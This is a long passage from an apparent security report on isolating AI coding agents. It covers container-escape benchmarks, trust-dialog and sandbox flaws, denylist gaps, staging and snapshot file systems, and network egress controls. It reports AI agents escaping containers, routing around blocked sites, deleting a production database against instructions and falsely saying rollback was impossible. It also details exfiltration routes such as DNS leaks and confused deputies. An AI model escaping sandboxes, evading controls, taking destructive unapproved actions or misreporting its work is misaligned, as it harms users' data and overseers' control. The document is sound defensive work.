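The entries for levels 1 and 2, the easiest, are calculated from the others. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49% of all attempts, or about 44 of 90. It succeeded in 14 of 35 attempts (40%) at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5, which leaves about 30 successes for the 30 attempts at levels 1 and 2. GPT-5 did about as well, succeeding in 50% of attempts overall and 40% at level 3. The easy tasks deserve the most attention because they involve mistakes that developers make in practice, such as giving a container full administrator powers or access to the service that controls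 Docker.

Smaller models did worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of attempts and GPT-OSS-120B, a model with downloadable weights, in 16%. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27%, well below its predecessor. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skill at such tasks. Unwillingness is another possible reason, since their transcripts show that GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed attempts and often asked for authorisation. A low score can therefore mean that a model is unwilling to escape, not just unable, and an operator shouldn't rely on that unwillingness if a different prompt might remove it.

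Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. This trend holds across the tasks as a whole, but individual tasks may not follow it. Many attempts cost about a dollar each, so a spending limit of twenty dollars, which might be sensible for ordinary work, would pay for many attempts to escape. An operator who tests a sandbox with a small budget and sees no escapes has learned little about what would happen with a larger budget.

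In another experiment, the models received a hint that identified the weakness. Opus 4.5 then succeeded about twice as often on hard tasks, while GPT-5's success rate hardly changed except when its budget was very small. So finding the weakness was a large part of the difficulty, at least for Opus 4.5.

While building the benchmark, the researchers found that models had escaped by four unplanned routes. Two relied on default login details in the virtual-machine layer, and two on known kernel flaws other than the intended one. The researchers removed all four. Since a team building an escape test left default login details in place, ordinary development teams probably do too.

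### The update with newer models

Within two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues tested four newer models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks at least once in five attempts, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. The new runs had a budget of 100 million tokens, forty times the original. The improvement therefore reflects both better models and longer runs, and the main comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

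That comparison also appears to mix two measures. The update lists the earlier result for Opus 4.5 as 56%, but the original figure was 49%. Probably 49% is the share of attempts that succeeded and 56% is the share of tasks solved at least once, since 10 of 18 tasks is 56%. Mythos Preview's 100% is also a share of tasks. It failed in 14 attempts, so if it made 90 like the earlier models, it escaped in about 84% of them. If these assumptions are right, the success rate rose from 49% to about 84% of attempts, or from 56% to 100% of tasks.

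In all 14 failures, the sandbox stopped responding. Marchand and colleagues found that models sometimes crashed the container or the whole virtual machine while trying to exploit a flaw. They count a crash as a failure because, in a real deployment, it would attract attention and end the agent's run. That is a fair way to measure escape, but on a server where many customers' containers share one kernel, a failed escape that crashed the kernel would take all of them offline.

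The tests leave out much of what would protect a real system. The researchers planted every weakness, and some of the kernel flaws have had fixes for years. No defender was watching, and the models had no need for stealth. The results show that a capable model told to escape can usually get out of a container with a known weakness. They don't measure how likely a model is to escape an up-to-date, carefully configured container, or how likely an agent doing ordinary work is to try. The results may also understate the danger in some respects, because the benchmark excludes undisclosed flaws and used a simple harness without web search or long-term memory.

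### The hypervisor as a minimum

According to Marchand and colleagues' summary of its guidance, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the isolation standard containers provide generally too weak to be a strong boundary on its own. The NCSC recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and privileges that the work doesn't need. Marchand and colleagues also advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

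Large cloud companies already use microVMs or gVisor for much of this work, but much open-source agent software still relies on plain Docker, which Marchand and colleagues attribute to performance and compatibility. Developers know Docker, their existing images run in it, and it works on rented servers that can't start virtual machines of their own.

Stronger isolation sometimes breaks agent workflows. According to GitLab's incident record *2026-06-03* (2026), projects with the default configuration could not start agent workflows while the sandbox was on, because its network proxy did not support a type of connection that a recent change required. Projects with custom set-ups kept working. Such an outage gives users a reason to turn the sandbox off, and some will forget to turn it back on. OpenAI writes that stricter security for its research environments brought "great cost and delays".

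For code that an agent writes itself, the NCSC's position is stronger. The case for plain containers depends on the code being reasonably trustworthy, and an agent that reads outside text can end up running a stranger's code. Following the advice is often easier than it sounds. A company that rents a virtual machine for a single agent and runs a plain container inside it already has a hypervisor between the agent and everyone else. Code that escapes the container then reaches only a machine with nothing else on it, provided the machine holds no valuable credentials. Docker Desktop on a Mac also runs its containers inside a virtual machine, though any folder the developer shares with the container remains exposed. The danger is greatest when a plain container shares a kernel with other people's work or with the company's important services.

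OpenAI combines several barriers, including restricted containers, lightweight virtual machines, identity controls and traffic filters, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). A hypervisor does not block connections that the operator has deliberately allowed. *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, a tutorial on a Google developer forum, warns that agent-written code in an ordinary build container may obtain cloud credentials or reach internal systems over the network without attacking the kernel.

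### When the sandbox does not start

GitLab's agents run as jobs on machines called runners. GitLab sandboxes each job with Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, a tool that restricts file and network access. The job needs permission to create its own namespaces to set up the sandbox. According to GitLab's documentation page *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if the tool is missing or the job lacks that permission, the agent runs without the sandbox by default. The job log shows a warning, but the network rules don't apply, so the agent can contact any address the runner can reach.

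This is failing open, and it is easy to miss because the work still gets done. GitLab says in a guide to testing the sandbox, "A flow can run fine and still be unprotected" (a flow is one of its agent tasks). Administrators often forbid containers to create namespaces, because that reduces the number of kernel features open to attack. On such a runner, this restriction could also switch off the sandbox inside the container.

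GitLab 19.6 added a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". Once an administrator or the owner of a top-level group selects it, a job that can't start the sandbox fails, and individual projects can't override the setting. The agent becomes less available, since a missing package now stops it, but the setting is usually the better choice for an agent that runs code unattended.

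GitLab documents that the setting can't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own container image or a set-up script that runs before the agent starts. The setting depends on finding the sandbox program in the job, and such a project controls which program runs under that name. GitLab suggests restricting outbound traffic on the runner itself, where the project's files can't override the restriction. Its guide also shows how to run a test job that prints evidence of which restrictions are in force.

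## Files, project settings and undoing changes

A sandbox limits the programs inside it, but an agent's work usually has to leave the sandbox. A coding agent edits a project folder on a developer's computer, and the developer's editor, version-control tools and test runner read the same folder from outside the sandbox. Some of those programs run commands in project files, so an agent can cause code to run on the host by writing a file, even if the kernel and hypervisor have no flaws. A microVM doesn't prevent this if it shares the folder.

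Suppose the incident agent keeps its analysis scripts in a folder that an engineer also opens in an editor, and an attacker plants a log line that gets the agent to add a settings file there. Nothing in the sandbox runs the file, but when the engineer opens the folder, the editor loads the settings and runs the command they contain with the engineer's access to passwords and servers.

### Host programs that trust the agent's files

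*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported seven flaws of this general kind in four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent stayed within its sandbox's limits but wrote something that a trusted program outside later ran or loaded. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors such handoffs.

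| What failed | Flaws | Products | Outcome in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host programs ran or loaded project files that the agent could change | 4 | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) | Fixed in Cursor; Google downgraded the Antigravity report |
| A sandbox profile allowed everything that it did not forbid | 1 | Antigravity | Google downgraded the report |
| A list of safe commands checked the command's name but not its arguments | 1 | Codex | Fixed |
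| The agent could reach a powerful background service | 1 | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Listed as fixed |

The background service was the Docker daemon, which has wide authority over the host. An agent that can send requests to the daemon can use it as a confused deputy to do what the sandbox forbids.

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but judged the flaws difficult to exploit, because the user must first trust a malicious project or fall for some other deception. That requirement makes an attack less likely, but it gives less protection to developers who open strangers' projects every week, and it doesn't apply when an agent writes a harmful settings file by mistake. Cohen and colleagues reproduced the flaws themselves but don't estimate how often attackers use them.

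### Acting before the check

When a coding agent starts in a new folder, it usually asks whether the user trusts the project. The question protects the user only if nothing in the project takes effect before the user answers. Two flaws in Claude Code, since patched, let parts of a project take effect before the answer. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), written for the security company Check Point, describes both.

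In the first, CVE-2025-59536, Claude Code could run code from a project before the user had accepted the trust dialog. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 and notes that the user had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. This condition hardly limits the risk, since the dialog exists for untrusted folders. Version 1.0.111 fixed the flaw.

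The second, CVE-2026-21852, involved a project setting that determined where Claude Code sent its requests to the model. According to *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), versions before 2.0.65 sent requests to the address in this setting before showing the trust prompt. A malicious project could therefore send the user's API key, the secret that identifies the paying customer, to an attacker's server. Check Point warned that in a shared workspace, someone who stole one key could read, change or delete colleagues' files and run up charges.

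MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes another flaw of this type, in which plugins for Yarn, a tool that installs software packages, could run before the user accepted the same dialog. Version 1.0.39 fixed it. A coding agent starts other programs during its own startup, and each loads its own settings, so it is easy to miss one.

Rashidi classes the first flaw as a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem, in which a program checks something and then acts on it after it has changed. The Claude Code flaws are slightly different and need a different remedy, because the action came before the check had finished.

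To avoid acting too early, the harness should treat the folder as plain data until the user consents. Until then, it should apply no settings from the folder, start no plugins and send no request that carries a credential. One way to do this is to have a small separate program ask for consent, and to start the main program only after the user agrees.

The harness needs to check settings and scripts again when it uses them, because they may have changed since they were approved. An engineer might trust a folder on Monday, and the agent might change the folder's settings on Tuesday. If the harness recorded only the folder's name, it will accept the new settings without asking. If it also stored a cryptographic hash of the settings, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does, it can ask again when the hash no longer matches. The same applies when staff approve one of the incident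 agent's scripts. The agent could still change the script in the brief gap between the second check and the script starting, so the harness should copy the approved script to a place the agent can't write to, check the copy, and run that.

A third remedy is to protect the settings, as GitLab did when it moved its sandbox's settings out of the agent's reach. The sandbox can also block the agent from writing any file that host programs load as settings. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval whenever an agent creates or changes such a file, and recording which files came from the user and which from the agent.

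It is hard to be sure that a list of protected files is complete. In one of the Cursor flaws, the sandbox recognised sensitive files by their path and missed some stored under another name. Cohen and colleagues therefore also advise running the helper programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible, which works even for files that nobody listed. This also helps in the most ordinary case, when a developer runs the project's tests. The agent may have written those tests, and rules about settings files won't stop them from running.

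### A contest for coding agents

The flaws at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 came from many independent researchers. The Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, chose Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets for its new coding-agent category. According to Rashidi, an entry had to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page, a repository or a media file, and cross a security boundary in ordinary use. The rules also excluded exploits that needed an unsafe mode or a mode without permission checks, so the results can't be blamed on users who had switched off their protection.

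One contestant won $40,000 for an attack on Codex that used a single flaw in how it handled special characters in its input. Two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used vulnerabilities already reported to the vendor, which the contest calls collisions. Collisions suggest that people searching separately find the same flaws, and that vendors knew of some flaws but had not yet fixed them. The event paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown vulnerabilities across all its categories. These results show that skilled people can break a product when there is money in it, but they are little evidence of how often criminals do.

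### Lists of forbidden commands

Many developers try to prevent damage by giving the agent a denylist, a list of commands that the harness must refuse. The harness compares the text of each proposed command with the list before running it. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 denylists for Claude Code, OpenCode and Codex from public GitHub projects, with 13,332 rules in total.

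Chen and Lin built a tool called ShellSieve to look for gaps. It first identifies which of seven file operations a list blocks, such as reading, deleting or changing the owner of a file. A language model then reads the documentation for the commands on a standard Linux system and proposes other commands that might perform the same operation. ShellSieve runs each proposal in a sandbox on a marked test file and counts it only if the operation has its expected effect, such as displaying the file's contents or removing the file. When a proposal fails, ShellSieve gives the model the error and up to five attempts to correct the command. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25, which an attacker could easily afford.

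The share of lists with at least one gap ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation. The share was sometimes lower among popular projects, but it was at least 44.4% in every group, and the most popular group contained only 11 lists. Chen and Lin also found an omission in the list built into Claude Code's automatic mode and reported it to Anthropic.

A list counts as fragile in these figures if it misses a single command. Chen and Lin also infer what a list was meant to prevent from what it blocks, so a list meant only to stop the most common accidental deletion counts as a failed attempt to prevent all deletion. Lists with gaps may still prevent quite a few accidents, but one gap is enough for an attacker, or an agent that looks for another way when blocked, to get around them.

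Less common commands were generally more likely to be missing from the lists, which suggests that the lists' authors didn't know about them. Commands with several functions got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands with one. Chen and Lin conclude that list authors leave out such commands on purpose because they have legitimate uses. That may be true, but a command that can do more things also has more chances to get past a list, whatever its author intended. Commands were missing much more often when their short documentation mentions the operation (40.1%) than when it doesn't (5.7%), so obscure features were not the main problem.

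To fully block reading a file, an author would have to add an average of 217 commands to a list, and installing another program could make that list incomplete again.

If an allowlist omits a command the agent needs, the agent can't do its work, and somebody notices and adds the command. When a dangerous command is missing from a denylist, everything appears to work until the agent uses it. Partly for this reason, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975 that systems grant access only by explicit permission. The Antigravity profile that Cohen and colleagues criticised allowed whatever it didn't explicitly deny, so the people who wrote it had to anticipate every dangerous feature of the operating system.

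Allowlists of command names can also fail, because a permitted command can do more than intended. In the Codex flaw, the list permitted a command that normally only reads, but it did more when given certain arguments. A list that permits a programming language's interpreter permits nearly anything. Rules work better when they restrict what a command can do instead of listing permitted names. If the kernel or file system blocks all writes outside one folder, it doesn't matter which command attempts them.

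### Holding changes for review

Even a rule about effects has to let the agent change the files it is working on, and the agent may change them badly, so recovery matters as much as prevention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering 13 harnesses from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts.) Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

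In 42% of the harmful cases and attacks, the damage extended beyond the project folder. Among the reports that mentioned recovery, the damage was permanent in 40%, took substantial effort to repair in 29%, and was easy to undo in 31%. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so the share of permanent damage is probably lower in ordinary use.

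Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the real files and delays the agent's changes. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store, and when the agent deletes one, YoloFS only records the deletion. The agent sees the folder as though the changes had happened, but the original files stay as they were. At the end, the user sees a list of the changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them, and the agent can't commit them itself.

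Staging would have helped in the tests by Qu and colleagues, where Claude Code deleted the only copy of the production passwords while tidying a folder. The deletion would have appeared in a list of five changes, and the user could have discarded it. Staging also delays the problem that Cohen and colleagues found. An editor running outside YoloFS reads the original files, so a harmful settings file doesn't affect it until the user commits. But the developer's usual tools can't read the agent's legitimate work until then either.

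YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can undo the changes and try something else. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as one that checks code for errors, secretly did damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in 10 tasks and asked the user in the remaining one. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal, even when a deployment script deleted a source folder, but the changes were still waiting for the user's review. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot.

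The measured overhead is low. Reading and writing large files ran within 2% of the speed of Ext4, the standard Linux file system underneath. In a test that included building the Linux kernel, the main added delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files. On 112 routine tasks, users had to answer 0.4 requests per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the success rate was about the same (99% and 98%).

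Staging still depends on someone reading the list of changes. Chen and Lin cite a figure that users accept 93% of approval requests, and a user who approves commands without reading them may well commit changes the same way. A single list of actual changes is at least easier to judge than a long series of commands. But nobody will read the whole list after a build that touched 100,000 files, so the harness would have to pick out deletions, changes to settings files and anything outside the project.

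Reading a file can have immediate effects that restoring the file won't undo, such as exposing a password to the model. YoloFS therefore lets the user mark locations, such as the home folder, where it must ask before the agent first accesses them. The user's answer can become a rule that applies to that path whichever command tries to open it.

### Snapshots of running programs

Restoring files isn't always enough to undo a change. Suppose the incident agent is running a program that has loaded a table of hosts. If the harness then restores an older version of the table, the program keeps using the newer version in its memory. A full snapshot has to save the files and the running programs at the same moment.

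Sandboxes can already undo an agent's changes by saving and restoring an entire virtual machine, but this is slow. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves only what changes between steps. In its coding tasks, an average step changed about 0.005% of the files' data and 12.2% of the programs' memory. For files, DeltaBox freezes the layer that holds recent changes and adds an empty layer on top, so it can go back by switching layers. For programs, it keeps a frozen copy of the process and restores it by creating a new process that shares the copy's memory until one of them changes something.

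Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with E2B and CubeSandbox, two existing sandboxes that save virtual machines:

| System | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms |

DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model's reply, so saving doesn't delay the agent. If the frozen process is no longer in memory, DeltaBox restores from disk in 9.29 milliseconds. In these tests, saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of the total running time with the other methods and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox.

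The developers designed DeltaBox for training models and for searches in which an agent tries many approaches and backtracks, and they tested it on those uses. For security, the main benefit is that an operator who saves once an hour because saving is slow could save after every command instead. Someone still has to notice the damage and choose the right snapshot, because one taken after an attacker planted a file will restore that file too. The snapshots also have to be stored where the agent can't access them. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, the usual tool for going back to earlier versions of code, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

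Transactions, which databases have used for decades, offer a related form of protection. A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all, so a failure halfway through doesn't leave a mixture of old and new. Rashidi describes a sandbox that applies this idea to an agent's actions. Its developer reports that it intercepted 100% of high-risk commands and undid 100% of failed transactions in his own tests. Given what Chen and Lin found about lists of dangerous commands, the first figure probably depends heavily on which commands he tried. Dong and colleagues add that this sandbox takes seconds to save and doesn't save the programs' memory.

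### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application on Replit, a service that writes and hosts software with the help of an agent. He reported that the agent had deleted the production database, which held live records, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent told him a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised, among other changes, to keep development and production databases separate.

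The agent's mistaken advice could have done lasting harm if Lemkin had believed it. Among the reports that described an agent's reaction, Zhong and colleagues classed 11% of the reactions as lying, including cases in which the agent made up recovery steps. Staff should check the backup system to find out what they can recover, and should practise recovering it before they need to.

A snapshot can only restore what it covers. YoloFS and DeltaBox save the agent's own environment, but a production database normally runs on another machine, and the agent changes it by sending commands over the network. Undoing those changes requires the database's own backups. If the last backup ran at 02:00 and the agent deletes everything at 11:00, restoring the backup still loses nine hours of data. If the database also keeps a log of every change, staff can restore the backup and replay the log up to the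 moment before the deletion, provided the agent couldn't delete the log as well.

Recovery gets harder when the agent has done other things in the meantime. The following cases are hypothetical, apart from the first:

| What the agent did | Does a snapshot reverse it? | What staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted database records | Yes, if it covers the database | Recover changes made since the snapshot |
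| Rewrote the application's code | Yes | Restart programs that have loaded the new code |
| E-mailed customers | No | Send a correction |
| Exposed a password | No | Replace the password and look for misuse |
| Paid a supplier | No | Ask for the money back |
| Cut a server off from the network | No | Reconnect it and deal with the effects of the outage |

Restoring the database can cause new problems. If the application e-mailed receipts between 02:00 and 11:00 and staff restore only the 02:00 backup, customers will have receipts for orders that no longer exist in the database. Staff then need the e-mail server's records to work out what happened.

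For actions like these, the protection has to come before the action. The harness can stage messages in an outbox, where they wait until a person approves them or a fixed time passes. It can also do the reversible work first and leave payments and messages until someone has checked the result. The delay does little harm to a customer newsletter but could be serious for an urgent warning from the incident agent, so the operator might exempt messages to the company's own security staff. An outbox also can't hold messages that a script sends over its own network connection.

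## Limiting network access

A script in a sandbox with an open network connection can upload a company's logs without escaping the sandbox. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) makes this point for Vercel, a cloud company that rents out microVMs for running agents' code. Preventing such uploads requires controls on egress, the traffic leaving the agent's environment.

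### From the script to the destination

Suppose the incident agent is trying to identify the owner of an unfamiliar address that db-3 is contacting. It writes a script that queries a reputation service, a website that tracks addresses used in attacks.

An operator can limit network access at the process where a request starts, by controlling which programs may use the network at all. NVIDIA describes a sandbox called OpenShell, whose proxy checks every outgoing connection for its destination, its port and the program making it, and blocks the connection unless a rule covers all three. A rule could let only the package installer contact a package server. But the proxy can't check why a program is connecting, and a rule that names the Python interpreter applies to every Python script the agent writes.

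Checks on network access have to run where the script can't change them. Telling programs which proxy to use isn't enough, because a program can ignore the setting. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, outside the microVM, and Linux redirects connections and name lookups through it regardless of what the script does. Docker's *Policies* describes a setup in which all traffic must leave through a proxy on the host, and any connection that isn't web traffic needs a separate rule.

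Next, the script has to look up the service's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). The operator can configure the resolver, the server that answers these lookups, to refuse any name that isn't on the allowlist. Otherwise, a script can leak data by including it in the name it looks up, because the resolver passes that name to a server run by the domain's owner.

Two products had this gap. OSV's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a sandbox that applied its allowlist to web requests but forwarded every DNS lookup. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes the gap in an Amazon service that runs code for agents. The security company BeyondTrust found that a mode configured for no network access still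 allowed DNS lookups, which was enough for two-way communication with an outsider. The issue has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Amazon called the behaviour intended and advised customers who need complete isolation to use a private network with a DNS firewall.

A proxy that filters domain names should also check the address each name points to, because a harmless-looking name can point to an internal address. In an early 2026 version, Docker checked the addresses of names that no rule explicitly allowed, and blocked names that pointed to private addresses or back to the host.

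The script then opens a connection, normally protected by TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. The site's name usually travels unencrypted at the start. According to Vercel's documentation, *Sandbox firewall*, the firewall compares this name with the allowlist and passes the connection on without decrypting it. The firewall therefore can't detect which page the script requests, which account it uses or what it sends. It also can't verify that the request goes to the site named at the start, since several sites may share the same servers. Many providers reject requests for a different site from the one named, but Vercel's firewall does not by default, and the company recommends allowing narrow host names whose servers host nothing else.

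Before sending its request, the script should check the service's certificate, which proves that the server controls the name it claims. This protects the script from impostor servers, but the operator can't rely on it to restrain a malicious script, which can skip the check. A certificate also doesn't show that the site's owner is trustworthy.

The proxy has to decrypt a request to enforce rules about its contents. It presents its own certificate, which programs in the sandbox trust, reads the request and opens a new encrypted connection to the service. The operator can then permit address queries and refuse uploads. The proxy can also add a password to the request without giving the script access to it. But the proxy handles everyone's unencrypted data, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base. Programs with their own list of trusted certificates may also need extra configuration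 to accept the proxy's certificate.

Rules at this level are easy to get wrong. In Vercel's firewall, for example, a rule that selects certain requests for special treatment doesn't block the others, which still reach the permitted site unchanged. The operator has to add a final rule to reject the rest.

When the request reaches the reputation service, it has passed all of the operator's controls. The service may store the data, show it to other customers or contact another machine, but only its reply passes back through the proxy.

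### Four degrees of restriction

| Method | What it can enforce | What it cannot see or control | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing leaves directly, provided lookups are also off | Data that leaves later in files or through the harness | Everything not already in the sandbox |
| Allowlist of sites | Which sites the agent contacts | What it sends, and what the site does with it | Sites that nobody listed |
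| Inspecting proxy | Which requests each site receives | The purpose of a permitted request | Programs that reject the proxy's certificate |
| Web-request filter for browsers | Which actions the agent takes on a site | Whether planted text caused a permitted action | Actions that the site's policy doesn't allow |

An inspecting proxy and a web-request filter read much the same data, but the filter also has a description of what each request means. This matters for agents that click and type in a browser. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ceLLMate* that the same click might open an e-mail or delete it, depending on the page. In a preliminary experiment, when they stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

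Meng and colleagues' Chrome extension checks the web requests that clicks produce. Adding a login key to a GitLab account, for example, sends a recognisable request no matter how the agent found the button. Website developers would publish an "agent sitemap" that links each type of request to an action, along with policies such as a spending limit for orders. A language model selects the policies that suit the user's task. In their tests, the policies blocked the prompt-injection attacks in WASP, a benchmark for web agents, and increased response times by 7.25% to 15%.

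The models that Meng and colleagues tested selected and filled in policies with over 94% accuracy, but if an error makes a policy too loose, the browser will enforce the wrong rule. Websites must also write and maintain the sitemaps, which they have little reason to do until many people use them. The design doesn't track data from one page to another, so an agent that has read something private can still put it in a request that the policy permits.

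The incident agent doesn't need a browser, so a proxy with a few narrow rules would suit it better. It is hard to say how much each method reduces successful attacks because there is little research. Rashidi placed only one of the 39 papers in his survey under network egress control. These methods only help if operators turn them on, and Vercel's default policy allows the sandbox to contact the whole public internet.

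### Reaching one system through another

Operators usually judge each service on an allowlist by the data that could leave through it. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that they also need to consider what the service can contact, because an agent that takes over the service can use its connections. OpenAI's test agents reached the internet this way in July 2026, through a package proxy on their allowlist.

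Suppose the incident agent may contact three services: the log store, the ticket system and a package mirror, which keeps local copies of software packages. This hypothetical company's systems have the following connections:

| System | What it can connect to |
|---|---|
| Log store (on the allowlist) | Backup store |
| Ticket system (on the allowlist) | E-mail server |
| Package mirror (on the allowlist) | Login server, public internet |
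| Backup store | Nothing further |
| E-mail server | Public internet |
| Login server | Staff database |
| Staff database | Nothing further |

Operators can find everything the agent might reach by starting with the three services on the allowlist, adding whatever those can connect to, and repeating until nothing new appears. The first round adds the backup store, the e-mail server, the login server and the public internet. The second adds only the staff database, and the third adds nothing, so an allowlist of three services means the agent might reach eight destinations.

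GitLab recommends limiting the mirror's outgoing connections to the registries it serves, the public collections it copies packages from. If this mirror uses one registry, the operator can block its connections to the rest of the internet. That closes the most dangerous route, but the internet stays in the set because the ticket system can send e-mail. The operator could give the ticket system a separate mail server that delivers only to staff. With both changes, the set still has eight members, but it includes the one registry instead of the internet.

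A further change reduces the number of systems the agent can reach to five, without removing anything from the allowlist. A separate machine downloads new packages and pushes them to the mirror, which serves them without checking logins. The mirror therefore needs no outgoing connections, and the agent can reach only the three allowed services, the backup store and the staff mail server.

This calculation gives an upper limit, because an agent may not be able to make a service use every connection available to it. The agent can use some connections without exploiting a flaw, as when the ticket system e-mails anyone named in a ticket. To use others, it must first find a vulnerability in the service. Those connections are still a risk, because the package proxy in the July incident had vulnerabilities that its users didn't know about.

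GitLab therefore advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the internet. It also suggests blocking the parts of a package proxy that ordinary downloads never use, such as its administration pages, and watching for unusual traffic. Normal package traffic consists of short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed, so long connections or repeated requests for missing packages stand out.

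Any calculation of what an agent can reach must include the destinations that the product itself allows. According to GitLab, flows in its own sandbox can always contact four destinations that administrators can't remove: the local machine, the host running the container, the customer's GitLab server and the service that coordinates the agents. Administrators therefore need to examine these four as starting points even if they add nothing to the allowlist.

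### The flaw in Vercel Sandbox

On 12 October 2026 AIR, a security start-up, disclosed a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that let an agent reach an unapproved server indirectly, without taking over a service. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that an agent could send a specially made certificate to an approved server and cause it to contact an unapproved one, which could carry data out. The sandbox never communicated with the unapproved server, so only permitted traffic passed through its firewall.

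The approved server acted as a confused deputy, so checking the first connection was not enough to control where data ended up. Vercel's documentation, last updated in September, warns that an allowlist doesn't determine which application behind a permitted name answers the request, but it doesn't mention that a permitted server can make further connections of its own.

Smalley gives no severity score. The demonstrated harm was a data leak. This is less serious than control of the host or access to another customer's sandbox, but it defeats the main purpose of an allowlist for anyone who keeps secrets in the sandbox. AIR found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw, but couldn't rule out that they had.

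Vercel had not fixed the flaw when Smalley's article appeared. Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, said Vercel needed time because it was unclear how to patch it. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Hoffman also said the flaw seemed longstanding. If so, it was probably present during the public contest that Vercel (2026) ran from 18 August to 1 September. The contest offered up to $1 million in rewards to researchers who could escape the sandbox. The top reward, $50,000, was for accessing another customer's data, so contestants had less reason to look for ways a customer's own data could leak.

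Until there is a patch, customers can turn off the network for code that doesn't need it. If the certificate travels in the opening handshake, having the firewall decrypt traffic might also help, because the script's connection would end at the firewall. That is an inference from Vercel's description of the firewall, and Smalley reports no test of it.

### Stolen data at a permitted destination

An attacker often doesn't need a separate server to receive stolen data. If the incident agent may upload files to a large storage provider, the attacker can open an account with the same provider. A script that uploads logs to the attacker's account then uses the same host name as a legitimate backup, so an allowlist of host names can't block one without blocking the other.

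The most direct remedy is to allow access only to destinations that belong to the company alone. Tuttle recommends allowing one storage bucket, a named area within a provider's storage, instead of the provider's whole network. If the provider gives each customer a separate host name, an ordinary allowlist can enforce this. Otherwise, a proxy has to check the account or bucket in each request. Even then, an attacker who can read part of the company's own space, such as public comments on its code, may be able to collect data sent there.

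A read-only mirror for downloads removes the obvious ways to upload something. But a request for a file still carries information, at least the file's name, and a mirror that fetches missing packages on demand sends that name outside the network. A mirror that serves only what staff have already loaded avoids this problem.

Limits on how much data an agent can send work well against bulk theft. At 10 megabytes a day, copying a 10-gigabyte database would take 1,000 days, which gives staff plenty of time to notice. But a password fits into a single request, so no practical limit will stop an agent from sending one. Like a spending limit, a volume limit has to apply to the combined total for all copies of the agent.

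The operator also needs to restrict DNS lookups. One way is to give the sandbox a separate resolver that answers for permitted names from a fixed table and never forwards queries. This is better than filtering a shared resolver, because a mistake in the table makes a lookup fail rather than letting it leave the sandbox. Operators can overlook lookups if they think only about IP addresses. In Vercel's firewall, for example, a policy that lists only IP address ranges leaves DNS lookups unrestricted, even when all the ranges are private.

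### Working offline

Turning off the network removes most of these problems but makes the agent much less useful. Tuttle lists cloning code, installing packages, calling a model, querying a database and uploading results as tasks that a disconnected sandbox can't do. The list slightly overstates the limits for agents whose harness runs outside the sandbox, since the harness can still call the model and fetch files. For example, the incident agent's script to total traffic by destination can run without a network if the harness gives it the logs, but the script that queries the reputation service needs a connection.

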